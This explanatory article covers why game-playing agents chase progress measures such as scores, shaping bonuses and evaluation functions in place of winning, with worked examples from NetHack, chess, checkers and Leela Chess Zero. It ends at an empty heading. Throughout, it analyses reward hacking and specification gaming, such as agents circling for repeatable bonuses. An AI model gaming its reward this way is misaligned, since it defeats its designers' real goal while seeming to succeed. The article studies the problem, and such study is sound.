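# Why Game-Playing Agents Pursue Measures of Progress Instead of the Goal

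## What is a measure of progress, and why do game agents need one?

A game-playing agent is a program that chooses moves in a game. Its designer usually wants it to win, but in most games no computer can work out whether a given move leads to a win. Designers therefore guide the agent with something easier to compute, such as the points on the screen, a count of the pieces on the board or a bonus for reaching new places. Any such quantity is a progress measure, and what the designer wants is the real goal. Progress on the measure often goes with progress toward the real goal, but sometimes the agent collects points or circles a target without winning. Games are useful for studying this problem because the real goal is usually known and anyone can check whether the agent reached it.

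NetHack, a dungeon game from 1987 drawn in text characters, shows why an agent needs a progress measure. The player's hero descends through more than 50 levels of monsters and traps, takes the Amulet of Yendor from the bottom, climbs back out, crosses five very hard final levels and offers the amulet to a god, which players call Ascension. Death is permanent, and the next game starts at the top of a newly generated dungeon, so a memorised route is useless. *The NetHack Learning Environment* (Küttler, Nardelli and colleagues, 2020) turned the game into a testbed for AI agents and put the length of a successful expert game at tens of thousands of turns. Even people rarely win. In the month that *diff History for Neural Language Agents* (2023) sampled, about 0.96% of the games on one public server ended in Ascension.

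A program can easily detect Ascension, but an agent learns little from a reward given only for Ascension. In reinforcement learning, the agent learns by trial and error. It acts, receives numbers called rewards, and becomes more likely to repeat the actions that brought higher rewards. Suppose the only reward is 1 for Ascension. An untrained agent presses keys more or less at random, dies on an early level and receives 0. Its next game also ends with 0, and its millionth probably does too. A game in which the hero fought sensibly gets the same reward as one in which he walked into a wall until he starved, so the agent can't learn from the rewards which way of playing is better. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Finds A Way*, give this as the reason researchers commonly train NetHack agents on the game score instead. *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder* (2026) still does this, using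 the change in the score as the reward at each step.

Programs have now won NetHack by other routes. Kenny (2026), in *An LLM Beat NetHack*, reports that the language model GPT-6 Astra won on September 21, 2026, on its third attempt and after 37,140 turns, with access to the game's source code. In November the software-testing company Antithesis announced a search system that finds a winning path in nearly 80% of randomly generated games within five minutes. Ryan, Khan and Wilson (2026), in *Beating the frontier on NetHack*, describe the earlier wins by bots and by Astra as narrow and lucky. They also say the company learned from NetHack that an AI approach to the game has no hope without rewards for curiosity, which are a measure of progress.

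### Reward and value

Reinforcement learning has a small vocabulary. A state is the situation the agent is in, an action is something it can do there, and a policy is the rule by which it chooses an action in each state. Each action brings a reward, which may be zero or negative. The return is the sum of the rewards from some moment onward, with later ones scaled down by a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1:

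return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

The value of a state is the average return the agent gets if it starts there and follows its policy. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) denotes this by V_π(s), where s is the state and π is the policy.

A hero stands at a fork in a game where γ is 0.9. The left path leads to a coin worth 1, and picking it up ends the game. The right path leads into an empty passage, and one step further on is a chest worth 10, which also ends the game. Going left has a return of 1, and going right has a return of 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9. Entering the passage earns a reward of 0, but the passage has a value of 10 because the next step reaches the chest. An agent that chose by the next reward alone would go left, while one that chose by value would go right.

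The value of the passage depends on what the hero will do there. If his policy is to turn round and fetch the coin, the passage is worth only 0.9. Delay also lowers the value. If the chest is 22 steps from the fork, it is worth 10 × 0.9²² at the fork, which is just under 1, so the coin becomes the better choice.

In chess, a move's reward can be very different from its value. If an agent gets a reward of 1 for winning and 0 for everything else, a queen sacrifice that forces checkmate has a reward of 0 but a value close to 1.

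A progress measure can be used as a reward or as an estimate of value, and the two uses lead to different behavior. For example, a chess program might count being a queen ahead as 9. If it uses the 9 as an estimate of value to compare the positions it could move to, it will head for positions where it is a queen ahead, but it gains nothing by staying in them. If it instead receives a reward of 9 for every move on which it is a queen ahead, moving pieces aimlessly for forty moves gives it a total reward of 360 before discounting, whereas checkmate ends the rewards.

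An accurate estimate of value doesn't make up for a poor reward. An agent that trains on NetHack's score learns how much score to expect from each state, and even a perfect estimate of that doesn't give its chance of Ascension.

### Why exact values are out of reach

An agent that knew the exact value of every position would need no progress measure. In *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, Shannon (1950) explained why a chess program cannot have this knowledge. He started from a result in game theory. Chess involves no chance and hides nothing from either player, so every position P is a forced win for White, a forced win for Black or a draw. An exact evaluation f(P) would therefore be +1, −1 or 0, and a machine that could compute it would play perfectly by looking one move ahead.

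Some games do have such a function. In Nim, players take matches from piles. If the pile sizes are written in binary, one under another, and every column contains an even number of ones, the player to move will lose against perfect play. Otherwise, that player can force a win. Nobody has found a similar shortcut for chess, so the remaining method is to play out every line to its end and work backwards. Shannon assumed about 30 legal moves in a typical position. One move by each side then gives roughly 1,000 possibilities, and a game of 40 such pairs gives 10¹²⁰ lines of play. He wrote that a machine checking a million lines a second would need over 10⁹⁰ years to choose its first move (a very loose lower bound, since his figures give about 10¹⁰⁶). A table with the right move for every position would need around 10⁴³ entries. Computers are now vastly faster, and exact tables cover endings with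 up to seven pieces, but the full game remains unsolved.

Shannon proposed to evaluate positions approximately, as human players do. His sample formula counts a queen as 9, a rook as 5, a bishop or knight as 3 and a pawn as 1. It takes off half a point for each doubled, backward or isolated pawn, adds a tenth of a point for each legal move available, and subtracts the same total for the opponent. These coefficients were his rough guesses. He wrote that the principles behind them have only "a kind of statistical validity", and that a counterexample could probably be found to any of them. The formula is also unreliable in the middle of an exchange, when one side may be a queen ahead for only one move. Shannon's program would therefore look some moves ahead, assume the best replies from the opponent, and apply the formula only to quiet positions.

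Shannon included checkmate in the formula by giving the king a value of 200, more than all the other terms could add up to. The real goal is therefore part of the same sum as the pawns, and it outweighs them only when a mate is close enough for the search to find. He also defended the approximate formula's sliding scale against the three exact values for a win, a draw and a loss. Between perfect players, the smallest winning advantage is as good as mate in one, but players who make mistakes can win easily with an extra queen and may find it very hard to win with an extra pawn.

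### The kinds of progress measure

Shannon described an evaluation function, which is a progress measure that a searching program applies to positions it cannot follow to the end of the game. The program has to evaluate every position where the search stops, so the function must be quick to compute, which limits what it can take into account. It leaves out whatever happens after the search stops, except to the extent that the features it counts predict later play.

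A game score takes even less work to obtain, because the game already computes it. A score that the agent receives as the game's own reward is a task reward. NetHack's score rises with the depth reached, the enemies killed, the gold collected and the knowledge gained about potions, scrolls and wands. Küttler and colleagues recommended it as a sensible proxy for incremental progress, but doubted that maximising it would be enough to solve the game. Figures from a 2021 competition support both points. *Insights from the NeurIPS 2021 NetHack Challenge* (Hambro, Mohanty and colleagues, 2022) puts the average score of a winning human game at 6.98 million, far above the winning agent's median of 5,300, so the score does separate strong play from weak. But a player can win with as few as 12,200 points, and some experts deliberately keep their score low while winning. The score also doesn't show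 how the points were earned, and many high-scoring agents in the competition stayed near the top of the dungeon killing monsters.

If the task reward comes too seldom, the designer can speed up learning by adding a hand-written bonus, called a shaping reward. In a set of StarCraft II battles that Dharna and colleagues describe, the designers rewarded agents for each bit of damage done to enemy units. A reward for victory alone would have given the agents little to learn from. Such a bonus takes very little computation, but writing it requires knowledge of the game, and it leaves out whatever the designer failed to foresee. In this case, the designers did not foresee that some enemy units regrow their shields. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) warn in *Specification gaming* that a shaping reward can change which policy is best, unless it has a particular mathematical form.

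Novelty rewards, which an agent receives for reaching states unlike those it has met before, require almost no knowledge of the game. They are called intrinsic rewards because the agent computes them itself. One common version, which Küttler and colleagues tried in NetHack, trains one neural network to predict the output of another whose random weights never change. The reward is the size of the prediction error, which is large in unfamiliar states. This requires extra computation at every step, but it may help the agent cross long stretches without any task reward and stumble on the next one. Because the calculation doesn't include the real goal, an agent can keep earning rewards for new scenery that has nothing to do with winning.

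The remaining kind of measure is a learned judgement of progress. People, or a language model, compare stretches of play and pick the one that seems nearer the goal, and a separate model learns to predict their choices. This is attractive because, as Krakovna and colleagues note, recognising a good outcome is often easier than specifying one. The judgements are expensive to collect, but the trained model can rate new play without more of them. Its ratings leave out whatever the judges could not see or did not understand, and they may be wrong for play unlike anything the judges rated.

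A measure of progress can be based on records of past games instead of opinions. *BALROG* (2024), a set of game tests for language models, uses human NetHack games to estimate how often players who reached a given dungeon level or experience level went on to ascend. The start of the game counts as 0% progress and Ascension as 100%. This measure is much closer to a value than the score is, but it is the value under human policies. A human who reaches dungeon level 10 has usually picked up armour and experience on the way, so an agent that just runs down the stairs to that level has a much lower chance of ascending.

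### Reward hacking and Goodhart's law

Reward hacking means earning high reward in a way that fails the purpose the reward was written for. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) formalised the idea by comparing a proxy reward, which the agent optimises, with the true reward. They call a proxy hackable if switching from some policy to another would raise the expected return on the proxy but lower the expected return on the true reward, and unhackable if no switch would do this.

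Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that gives 1 for the attic, 1 for the bedroom and 0 for the kitchen is incomplete but unhackable, meaning that no choice of rooms scores higher than another on the proxy while being worth less to the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, which is worth twice as much to the owner. Leaving things out is therefore sometimes harmless, but it is hard to tell when.

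Skalse and colleagues also proved that if the agent may choose among all policies, including those that pick actions at random with any probabilities, a proxy can be unhackable only when either it or the true reward ranks all policies equally. No useful progress measure is therefore unhackable in this setting. However, the proof shows only that some change of policy would raise the proxy while lowering the true reward, and training may never find that change. For any finite set of policies, nontrivial unhackable pairs of proxy and true reward always exist.

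Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is an older and looser statement of the same problem: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Among people who play NetHack to win, a high score is decent evidence of skill. It becomes weaker evidence once an agent is trained on the score, because the agent will do whatever earns points, including things that people trying to win would ignore.

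How much reward hacking one finds depends partly on the definition. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) counts a policy as reward hacking only if optimising the proxy leaves it with less true reward than some base policy. If Ascension is the only true reward in NetHack, an agent that gathers points on the upper levels and never ascends is reward hacking relative to human players, who sometimes ascend, but not relative to an untrained agent, which never ascends either.

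## When does the measure of progress outweigh the goal?

A small bonus can add up to more than a large goal if the agent can keep collecting it. Suppose an agent is 200 steps from a goal that is worth 100 and ends the game. Close by is a bonus worth 1, which the agent can collect every time it walks a five-step circuit, for as long as it likes. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, the returns are:

goal: 100 × 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 13.4

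circuit: 0.99⁵ + 0.99¹⁰ + 0.99¹⁵ + … = 0.99⁵ / (1 − 0.99⁵) ≈ 19.4

An agent that maximises its return will therefore walk the circuit forever. This is the correct choice under the rewards it was given, because the circuit earns more than reaching the goal.

With these rewards and distances, no discount factor makes winning the better choice. Discounting cuts the distant goal to less than a seventh of its size, but a more patient agent would still choose the circuit. With γ = 0.999, the goal is worth about 82 and the circuit about 199. As γ approaches 1, the circuit's total grows without limit, while the goal can never be worth more than 100. A less patient agent would also choose the circuit, since at γ = 0.95 the goal is worth almost nothing and the circuit 3.4. The goal comes closest to matching the circuit at around γ = 0.995, where it is worth 36.7 and the circuit 39.4.

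We can also compare walking one more lap with leaving for the goal immediately. At γ = 0.99, the lap's five-step delay lowers the present value of the goal by about 0.66, but the lap earns a bonus worth 0.95, so the agent should walk it. Afterwards the agent is back where it started and faces the same choice. At γ = 0.999, the delay lowers the goal's present value by only 0.41, which makes the extra lap even more attractive.

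A time limit changes the agent's best plan. If the game stops after 1,000 steps and the agent doesn't discount future rewards, it earns the most by spending 800 steps on 160 laps and then walking to the goal, for a total reward of 260. But the agent can only do this if it knows how much time is left.

### What gives the circuit its advantage

The frequency of the bonus matters. If the circuit took ten steps instead of five, circling would be worth 9.5 at γ = 0.99, and the agent would go to the goal. At γ = 0.999, circling would be worth 99, and the agent would circle instead.

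Even a tiny bonus adds up if it comes on nearly every step. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) had a language model write bonuses for agents in a grid world, where the agent must find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal square. One bonus gave the agent 0.02 for each step forward. With their discount factor γ of 0.99, collecting that bonus on every step would add up to 2, while finishing the task brings at most 1. The agent learned to walk in circles and finished about 5% of the time. Agents without any bonus succeeded 2.3% of the time, so the bonus may not have made things worse, but agents with a bonus designed by people succeeded every time.

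Whether the agent can repeat the bonus matters more than how often it comes. If the bonus in the example disappeared after the first lap, the agent would collect it and then go to the goal. Zhai, Baek and colleagues compared one-time and repeatable bonuses in a small Pac-Man game in *Computational Benefits of Intermediate Rewards for Goal-Reaching Policy Learning* (2021). The player wins by eating all the food pellets before a ghost catches it. The researchers kept the reward at 10 for winning and −10 for losing. They varied the reward for eating a pellet, which the player can earn only once per pellet, and the reward for surviving another step, which it can earn repeatedly.

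| Reward per pellet | Reward per step survived | Games won after 1,000 training games | Games won after 2,500 training games |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6% | 96.0% |
| 1 | 0 | 78.0% | 98.4% |
| 10 | 0 | 93.6% | 97.9% |
| 1 | 1 | 2.5% | 12.9% |

Rewarding pellets made the agent learn much faster, and it did no harm even when one pellet was worth as much as winning. With the survival reward, the agent focused on dodging the ghost instead of eating pellets, and the ghost eventually caught it. Its win rate was still rising when training stopped, so slower learning may explain part of the gap in win rate.

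One-time bonuses can still change the agent's route. In a maze with three routes to the exit, Zhai and colleagues gave the agent a reward of 2 for each key it picked up and each door it opened. When the exit was worth 10, the agent settled on a 24-step route with more keys and doors. When the exit was worth 1,000, it took the shortest route, at 12 steps. It reached the exit in all 100 trials either way.

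An agent that can collect a bonus repeatedly may never reach the goal. Zhai and colleagues give an example in which the goal is worth 10 and the agent earns 100 for every step it spends on a certain square, where it can stay by walking into a wall. At γ = 0.9, staying there is worth 1,000. Even if the goal were only one step away, any bonus above 1 per step would make staying the better choice.

They therefore recommend small rewards for states that the agent can revisit, and they find this pattern in the rewards OpenAI used for its agent in the battle game Dota 2. The agent received 5 for winning and between 2.25 and 6 for destroying buildings, each of which could be destroyed only once. The rewards for experience and gold, which it could keep gaining, were 0.006 or less.

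Designers can also give a bonus only once instead of repeatedly. *Learning to Navigate in Cities Without a Map* (2018) describes an agent that earns early rewards as it nears its destination, but only once at each location, so it can't keep collecting them by wandering nearby.

A third option is to penalize the agent for losing progress by as much as it was rewarded for making it. *ViStep-RL* (2026) considers bonuses that depend only on the level of progress before and after a step. It proves that unless such a bonus has the form h(after) − h(before) for some function h, the agent receives a net reward or penalty for going around some closed loop. Ng, Harada and Russell had already traced some well-known failures of shaping rewards to bonuses that were not differences in a potential, in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (1999).

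The circuit also has an advantage because winning ends the game. Suppose winning instead returned the agent to the start, where it could win again. The series of wins would be worth 15.5 at γ = 0.99, still less than the circuit, but 451 at γ = 0.999, more than twice as much as the circuit. A higher γ favors winning in this version because a win every 200 steps brings 0.5 per step, while the circuit brings only 0.2.

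One task in *DERAIL* (2020), a set of small diagnostic tasks, isolates the effect of ending the game. The agent can alternate between two states until time runs out, or move to a third state that ends the game early. It does best by staying until the end if every reward is +1, and by leaving at once if every reward is −1. Since the reward is the same in every state, the best choice depends only on whether that reward is positive or negative.

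This affects agents that learn a reward from demonstrations. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) found that agents given a positive reward at every step failed to complete tasks, because finishing would have ended the rewards. With negative rewards, agents learned to complete the simpler tasks even when the reward contained no information from the demonstrations. Penalizing every step is not a safe remedy, though, because in many games the agent can also end the penalties by dying.

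### When the agent never finds the goal

In the circuit example, even an agent that knew the whole game would pass up the goal. But an agent can also circle when winning would bring the higher return, because it learns only from what it has tried. In a large game, it usually finds the bonus long before it first reaches the goal.

Suppose every step in the example offers two directions, only one of them right. An agent that moves at random completes the five-step circuit once in 32 attempts and the 200 steps to the goal about once in 10⁶⁰. Raising the goal's reward to 1,000 would make winning a much better choice, with a discounted return of 134 against 19.4 for repeating the circuit when γ is 0.99, but the agent would almost certainly never find this out.

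*Behaviour Suite for Reinforcement Learning* (Osband, Doron et al., 2019) includes a test of this problem called Deep Sea. The agent starts in the top left corner of an N × N grid and drops one row per step, moving either left or right. Each move right carries a penalty of 0.01/N, and moving left carries none. If the agent moves right on every step, it gets a treasure worth 1. The penalties for the whole trip total only 0.01, but an agent that has never seen the treasure learns from them to move left. Random play finds the treasure with probability 2⁻ᴺ, about once in a thousand games for N = 10 and once in 10¹⁵ for N = 50. Of the three algorithms the researchers compared, only Bootstrapped DQN, designed for efficient exploration, did well as the grid grew.

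In another standard test, River Swim, the agent has a small reward nearby and a large one upstream. Swimming left with the current always works, while swimming right often fails. *Space-sampled Value Decay* (2026) uses a river with six positions and rewards of 5 at the left end and 10,000 at the right. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (2025) uses rewards of 0.1 and 1, and reports that agents often settle on always swimming left, although always swimming right is the best policy.

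Better exploration will help an agent if the goal has a higher return than the circuit, but if the circuit's return is higher, the agent will just find the circuit sooner. Removing the bonus gets rid of the circuit, but an agent that needed the bonus to find the goal will again fail to find it.

### Rewarding a means as if it were an end

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) studies how large a bonus has to be before it does damage, for a common kind of mistake in which the designer rewards a state because it leads to something good. The paper calls such a state an instrumental goal, and the thing that is good in itself a terminal goal. Its counterexample, with only three states and two actions, shows that this mistake can be harmful. An agent that earns rewards in the states people value does not necessarily do the task as a person would.

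| State | True reward | If the agent chooses "move" | If the agent chooses "stay" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common state | 0 | It reaches the instrumental goal with probability ε, and otherwise remains | It remains |
| Instrumental goal | −1 | It goes to the terminal goal | It remains |
| Terminal goal | M | It returns to the common state | It returns to the common state |

The process never ends, and the designer wants the highest average reward per step, without discounting. Typically M is large and ε is small, so the agent spends most of its time in the common state waiting for a chance to advance.

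If M = 20 and ε = 1/100, a full round under the intended policy of always moving takes 102 steps on average, with 100 in the common state and one at each of the two goals. It brings 20 − 1 = 19, or about 0.19 per step.

Suppose the designer gives the agent a reward of b at the instrumental goal, instead of the true −1, because the agent has to pass through it. The agent now averages (b + 20)/102 per step if it always moves, and b per step if it stays at the instrumental goal. Staying is better if b is above 20/101, or about 0.2, a hundredth of the reward at the terminal goal. The agent will then move to the instrumental goal and stay there forever. Its true reward is −1 per step, the lowest average any policy can get.

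The best policy changes abruptly as the bonus b increases. At b = 0.19 it is still exactly what the designer intended, but at b = 0.21 it is the worst policy possible. A designer who tested only the smaller bonus would see no sign of the problem.

A bonus this small can outweigh the terminal goal because the agent can collect it on every step but reaches the terminal goal on only one step in 102. If the agent couldn't stay at the instrumental goal, the bonus would do no harm, since the agent would have to pass through the terminal goal to return.

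The environment therefore matters as much as the reward. In general, staying is better when b is above εM/(1 + ε). For M = 20 this gives:

| ε | Average time in the common state per round | True reward per step when always moving | Bonus above which staying is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/1,000 | 1,000 steps | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 1/100 | 100 steps | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| 1/15 | 15 steps | 1.12 | 1.25 |
| 1/2 | 2 steps | 4.75 | 6.67 |

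A bonus of 1 leads to the worst possible policy if ε is 1/100 but leaves the best policy unchanged if ε is 1/15, although the rewards are the same in both cases. As ε approaches 0, so does the bonus needed to change the best policy. The extreme case is a game that ends with the first win, since the agent can never win again. If the agent doesn't discount and has no time limit, any bonus it can collect forever will outweigh any finite reward for winning.

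### How much conflation is enough

Marklund and colleagues also proved a result about a whole class of mistaken rewards. They say that a reward conflates reward and value if it is a mixture of the two. Let r be the true reward, r̂ the reward that the agent maximises, and V\* the value of each state under the best policy. Because the process never ends, they measure value as the expected total by which future rewards exceed the long-run average. Then r̂ conflates r and V\* if

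c·r̂ + k = (1 − β)·r + β·V\*

for some constants c and k, where c is positive, and some β above 0 and at most 1. The number β is the degree of conflation. A β close to 0 means that r̂ is almost entirely true reward, and a β of 1 means that the agent receives value as if it were reward. The constants are there because rescaling all rewards, or adding the same amount to each, doesn't change which policy has the highest average. This holds only because the process never ends. In a game that the agent can end, adding a constant can change the best policy, as in the *DERAIL* task.

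With M = 20 and ε = 1/100, and the value of the common state set to 0, the numbers are:

| | Common state | Instrumental goal | Terminal goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward r | 0 | −1 | 20 |
| Value V\* | 0 | 18.6 | 19.8 |
| Mixture with β = 0.1 | 0 | 0.96 | 19.98 |

The instrumental goal has the lowest reward of the three states, but its value is nearly as high as the terminal goal's because the agent can reach the terminal goal in one step. Mixing in 10% of the value raises the reward at the instrumental goal from −1 to 0.96. That is well above 0.2, so the agent stays there. In this environment, a β of about 6% is enough to make it stay. The required β rises to about 13% if ε is 1/15, and falls to about 0.2% if M is 1,000 and ε is 1/1,000.

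Theorem 1 applies to the three-state example with any minimum degree of conflation, however small. If M is large enough and ε is small enough, every policy that maximises the average conflated reward has a true average reward of −1.

The proof uses two inequalities. The agent must earn more at the instrumental goal than in the common state, or it might never leave the common state. It must also earn more by staying at the instrumental goal than by cycling through all three states. Marklund and colleagues show that both inequalities hold if ε is below β/3 and M is above 9/β². For β = 0.1, these bounds are 1/30 and 900. The conditions are sufficient but far from necessary, as the example with M = 20 shows.

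Raising M, the value of the terminal goal, helps against a fixed bonus but makes the problem worse when rewards are conflated. If M rises from 20 to 200 while ε stays at 1/100, the bonus needed to hold the agent rises from about 0.2 to about 2. But the value of the instrumental goal comes from the terminal goal, so it rises too. With β still at 0.1, the conflated reward at the instrumental goal rises from 0.96 to 18.6, which gives the agent even more reason to stay.

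### Which environments are vulnerable

Marklund and colleagues identify two properties that make an environment sensitive to conflation. First, it has high-reward states that the agent can't visit often. Second, it has high-value states that the agent can visit often but whose true reward is well below average.

Winning usually ends the game, so an agent can do it only once, but it can often hold or revisit a promising position. A chess program that receives a reward for every move on which it is a queen ahead can keep collecting that reward by delaying checkmate. Similarly, an agent in the boat-racing game CoastRunners circled through the same targets instead of finishing the race.

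A vulnerable environment does no harm if the designer can reward only the goal and not the means of reaching it. Van Roy (2025) points out in *Reward Learning* that this is easy in chess, where a suitable reward is 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for every other position. It is harder when the reward comes from human judgements, because people tend to favour play that looks likely to lead to success.

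Marklund and colleagues prove the theorem only for the three-state example and leave a general theorem about environments with the two properties to future work. They also expect their definition of conflation to be too strict for real learned rewards, which are unlikely to be exact mixtures of true reward and value.

The second limit is probably less serious. In the three-state example, any reward that satisfies the two inequalities leads to the same bad policy, whether or not it fits the definition. It is harder to say how often real games resemble the example with a small ε. The theorem also describes the policy that maximises the conflated reward, which an agent in a large game may never find. The agent might get stuck on some other bonus first, or keep playing reasonably well because it never discovers that it could stay put.

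## Do chess and checkers programs lose sight of winning?

A chess or checkers program that searches ahead usually earns no rewards while it plays, but it still depends on a progress measure because its evaluation function determines which positions it aims for. Such a program may throw away a won game to keep a piece for a few more moves. Conversely, if a program judges its winning chances well and every move looks like a win, it has no reason to choose the move that makes progress.

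### Looking ahead to a fixed depth

The program lists its legal moves, then the opponent's replies to each, and continues until it reaches a set depth, counted in half-moves (one move by one player). It scores the positions at that depth with the evaluation function and then works backward, assuming that the opponent always picks the move with the lowest score and that the program itself picks the move with the highest. Programmers call this minimax. Suppose the program looks two half-moves ahead and chooses between two moves. The replies to the first lead to scores of +5 and −3, and the replies to the second lead to +1 and 0. The first move is worth −3 and the second 0, so the program plays the second.

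In *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers*, Samuel (1959) pointed out that if a program could search far enough ahead, the only question would be "Is the machine still in the game?" Since it normally can't look that far, it checks instead whether it has gained a piece and, if neither side has, whether it has a better position.

### Samuel's checkers program

Arthur Samuel's program learned checkers largely by playing against itself. A player loses at checkers when he cannot move, usually because he has no pieces left. Because this happens only once in a game, Samuel left it out of the formula the program used to evaluate positions and had the program check for it separately. The formula added up the program's advantage in pieces and 16 other terms, which the program picked from a list of 38. The program could replace these 16 terms and change their weights, but it could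 not alter the piece-advantage term. Samuel fixed that term because it set the program's goal. He wrote that if its sign were reversed, the program would learn to play better and better give-away checkers, in which players try to lose their pieces.

After each move, the program compared the score its formula had given the previous position with a score found by looking ahead from the current one. If the new score was higher, the formula had probably underrated the earlier position, so the program shifted weight toward the terms that had favored that position. If the new score was lower, it did the reverse. Over many games, the formula's immediate score should come to match the score from a longer look ahead.

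However, scores can agree with each other and still be wrong. Suppose a program scores three positions in a row, the last of which is a win. The learning rule makes no correction if the scores are 1, 1 and 1, but it also makes none if they are 0, 0 and 0. To rule out the zeros, the program needs a reward for winning or a fixed score for finished games, and Samuel's learning rule had neither. Samuel noted in a footnote that the program might keep only terms that never change, such as the number of squares on the board. He thought that the fixed piece-advantage term prevented this. It certainly makes this less likely, but the other terms could in principle cancel it out. For example, a term that rises and falls with the number of pieces could receive a large negative weight.

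Wins and losses did affect the learning, but only crudely. In self-play, one copy of the program, Alpha, adjusted its formula during the game while another, Beta, kept its formula fixed. If Alpha won, or was ahead when the game stopped, Beta took over Alpha's formula. After Alpha failed a few times, usually three, the program set the weight of Alpha's leading term to zero. Samuel saw this as a way out of a local peak, where every small change makes play worse. But the formula may instead have become consistent with itself while losing its connection to winning. A reset would help in either case, so we can't tell from its success which explanation is right.

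The program still became a better-than-average player, because having more pieces is closely tied to winning at checkers. Its main weakness after 28 games was that it had not learned to win with two kings against one when the lone king sheltered in a particular corner. The piece advantage stays the same throughout that ending, so it can't guide the program toward a win.

Gerald Tesauro's backgammon program TD-Gammon later used the same kind of comparison between successive positions, but with a reward for winning. Its first version had almost no built-in knowledge of backgammon, but after about 300,000 games against itself, it matched the best earlier programs. Its first games lasted hundreds or thousands of moves, but eventually one side won, almost by accident. This gave TD-Gammon wins to learn from, which an untrained agent in NetHack almost never gets.

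### The horizon effect

Even a sensible evaluation function can mislead a program if the search stops at the wrong moment. Berliner (1973), in *Some Necessary Conditions for a Master Chess Program*, named this the horizon effect. In his standard example, Black's pawns are about to trap White's bishop on a4. Friedel (2020), in *Darkness on the Horizon (1)*, works through the position with White played by a program that searches three half-moves ahead, then follows only captures until no important ones remain.

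If the bishop retreats to b3, Black attacks it by pushing a pawn to c4, and the program finds that it will lose the bishop. It then tries pushing its own pawn to e5, where it attacks a knight. If Black takes the bishop, White takes the knight and material is level, so Black does better to capture the pawn. White then retreats the bishop to b3, which uses up the three half-moves. Black can still trap the bishop by pushing to c4, but that isn't a capture, so the program doesn't consider it and calculates that it has saved the bishop by giving up a pawn.

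On its next turn, the program again detects the threat to the bishop. It trades a rook for a bishop, which again leaves the pawn push just beyond its search depth. On Shannon's scale, it has now given up 3 points, 1 for the pawn it lost earlier and 2 for the trade, to delay losing a bishop worth 3. It will lose the bishop anyway. Some early programs continued like this for five or six moves and went from well ahead to hopelessly behind.

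A minimax search is particularly prone to such mistakes because it picks the line with the best final score. That score can be high because the line is good or because the evaluation function overrates the final position. The more lines the program compares, the more chances it has to find an overrated one. Material might be a reliable guide in most positions and still fail in the ones the search selects. This resembles reward hacking, although the program has no reward and has learned nothing.

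The horizon effect can also keep a program from winning. In another of Friedel's positions, Black wins easily by letting White take a rook. Many programs of the early 1980s would instead try to save the rook by putting four pawns, one after another, in the way of White's bishop. The bishop takes all four, and the game is a draw.

Programs of the 1970s could also get stuck at a high score. In one ending, White could win by bringing his king around the side of the board to attack Black's pawns. A typical program would search five half-moves and move the king to the center, because its evaluation function gave points for a central king. From there every king move lowered the score, so the program would move the king away and back again, choosing whichever move lost the fewest points. The winning route was too long for the search to find, and its first steps led away from the center.

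Deeper search has removed most of these errors. Friedel reports that modern programs find a forced mate in the rook position within a second or two, and that the engine on his website wins it easily even with a thousandth of a second per move. But he also says some positions that people find fairly simple remain extremely difficult for engines.

### Leela's delayed wins

Leela Chess Zero is an open-source program modeled on DeepMind's AlphaZero. Its neural network learns from games the program plays against itself, and it outputs suggested moves and an estimate of the game's result. Leela therefore doesn't count pieces, and its estimates, unlike those from Samuel's formula, are tied to real results.

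Even so, Leela became known for dawdling in won games. In the forum thread *Leela (lack of) endgame technique?*, the chess programmer Oliver Brausch posted a game from May 2020 in which Leela beat Stockfish 11, one of the strongest conventional engines. Brausch judged that Leela had a won game from move 40. By move 128, Stockfish had only its king left, Leela had a pawn one step from promotion, and Stockfish's output showed that it could be mated in seven moves. Leela then made six moves with its king and knight before promoting the pawn to a rook instead of a queen. Eight moves later, it let Stockfish take the knight for nothing. Leela gave checkmate on move 192, its 49th move since that capture. A player can claim a draw once each side has made 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move.

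Leela played like this because almost every move kept the win. Suppose the network estimates a 99.8% chance of winning after promoting to a queen and 99.9% after an aimless king move. If both moves in fact win for certain, the difference is just an error in the estimates, but it can still determine which move Leela plays. Giving away the knight also doesn't change the result if the rook is enough to win. Leela's estimate didn't discount later wins either, so a win on move 192 counted as much as one on move 135.

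Whether this counts as a failure is debatable, since the real goal was to win and Leela won. In the discussion *Does someone have any ideas how to improve the endgame play?* (2020), Dietrich Kappe wrote that Leela's endgame results were quite good and that only the aesthetics were not. Other users pointed out that a hundred pointless moves give the program a hundred chances to turn a win into a draw. That objection seems fair, because a program with imperfect estimates may misjudge whether a slow move is safe.

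Samuel had met the same problem in a version of his program that memorized positions and their scores. With two kings against one, nearly every position is a win, so every move led to a position the program had stored as winning. Samuel fixed this by shrinking the score slightly for each half-move between the current position and the one the score came from. The program would then choose the quickest win or, if it was losing, the slowest loss. He wrote that several early attempts at learning had failed because they lacked this "sense of direction".

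Leela Chess Zero's developers added something similar. *Lc0 v0.25 has been released* (2020) announced a "moves left" output, which predicts how much longer the game will last and which the search can use to favor shorter wins. The developers also hoped to use it while generating training games, so that the network itself would learn to avoid shuffling its pieces. In *Lc0 soon to support chess960 ?*, a forum thread about the new version, Karlson Pfannschmidt predicted, without giving measurements, that users with the right settings would most likely see much less shuffling in won positions.

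A preference for short wins is meant to help a program finish games, but it must be weak, or the program will give up certain wins for faster, riskier ones. Suppose the program scores each option by its estimated percentage chance of winning, minus 0.1 for each remaining move. A certain win in 120 moves then scores 88, while a 90% chance of winning in 10 moves scores 89. The program would choose the faster option and fail to win about one such game in ten.

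### What the endgame tests measured

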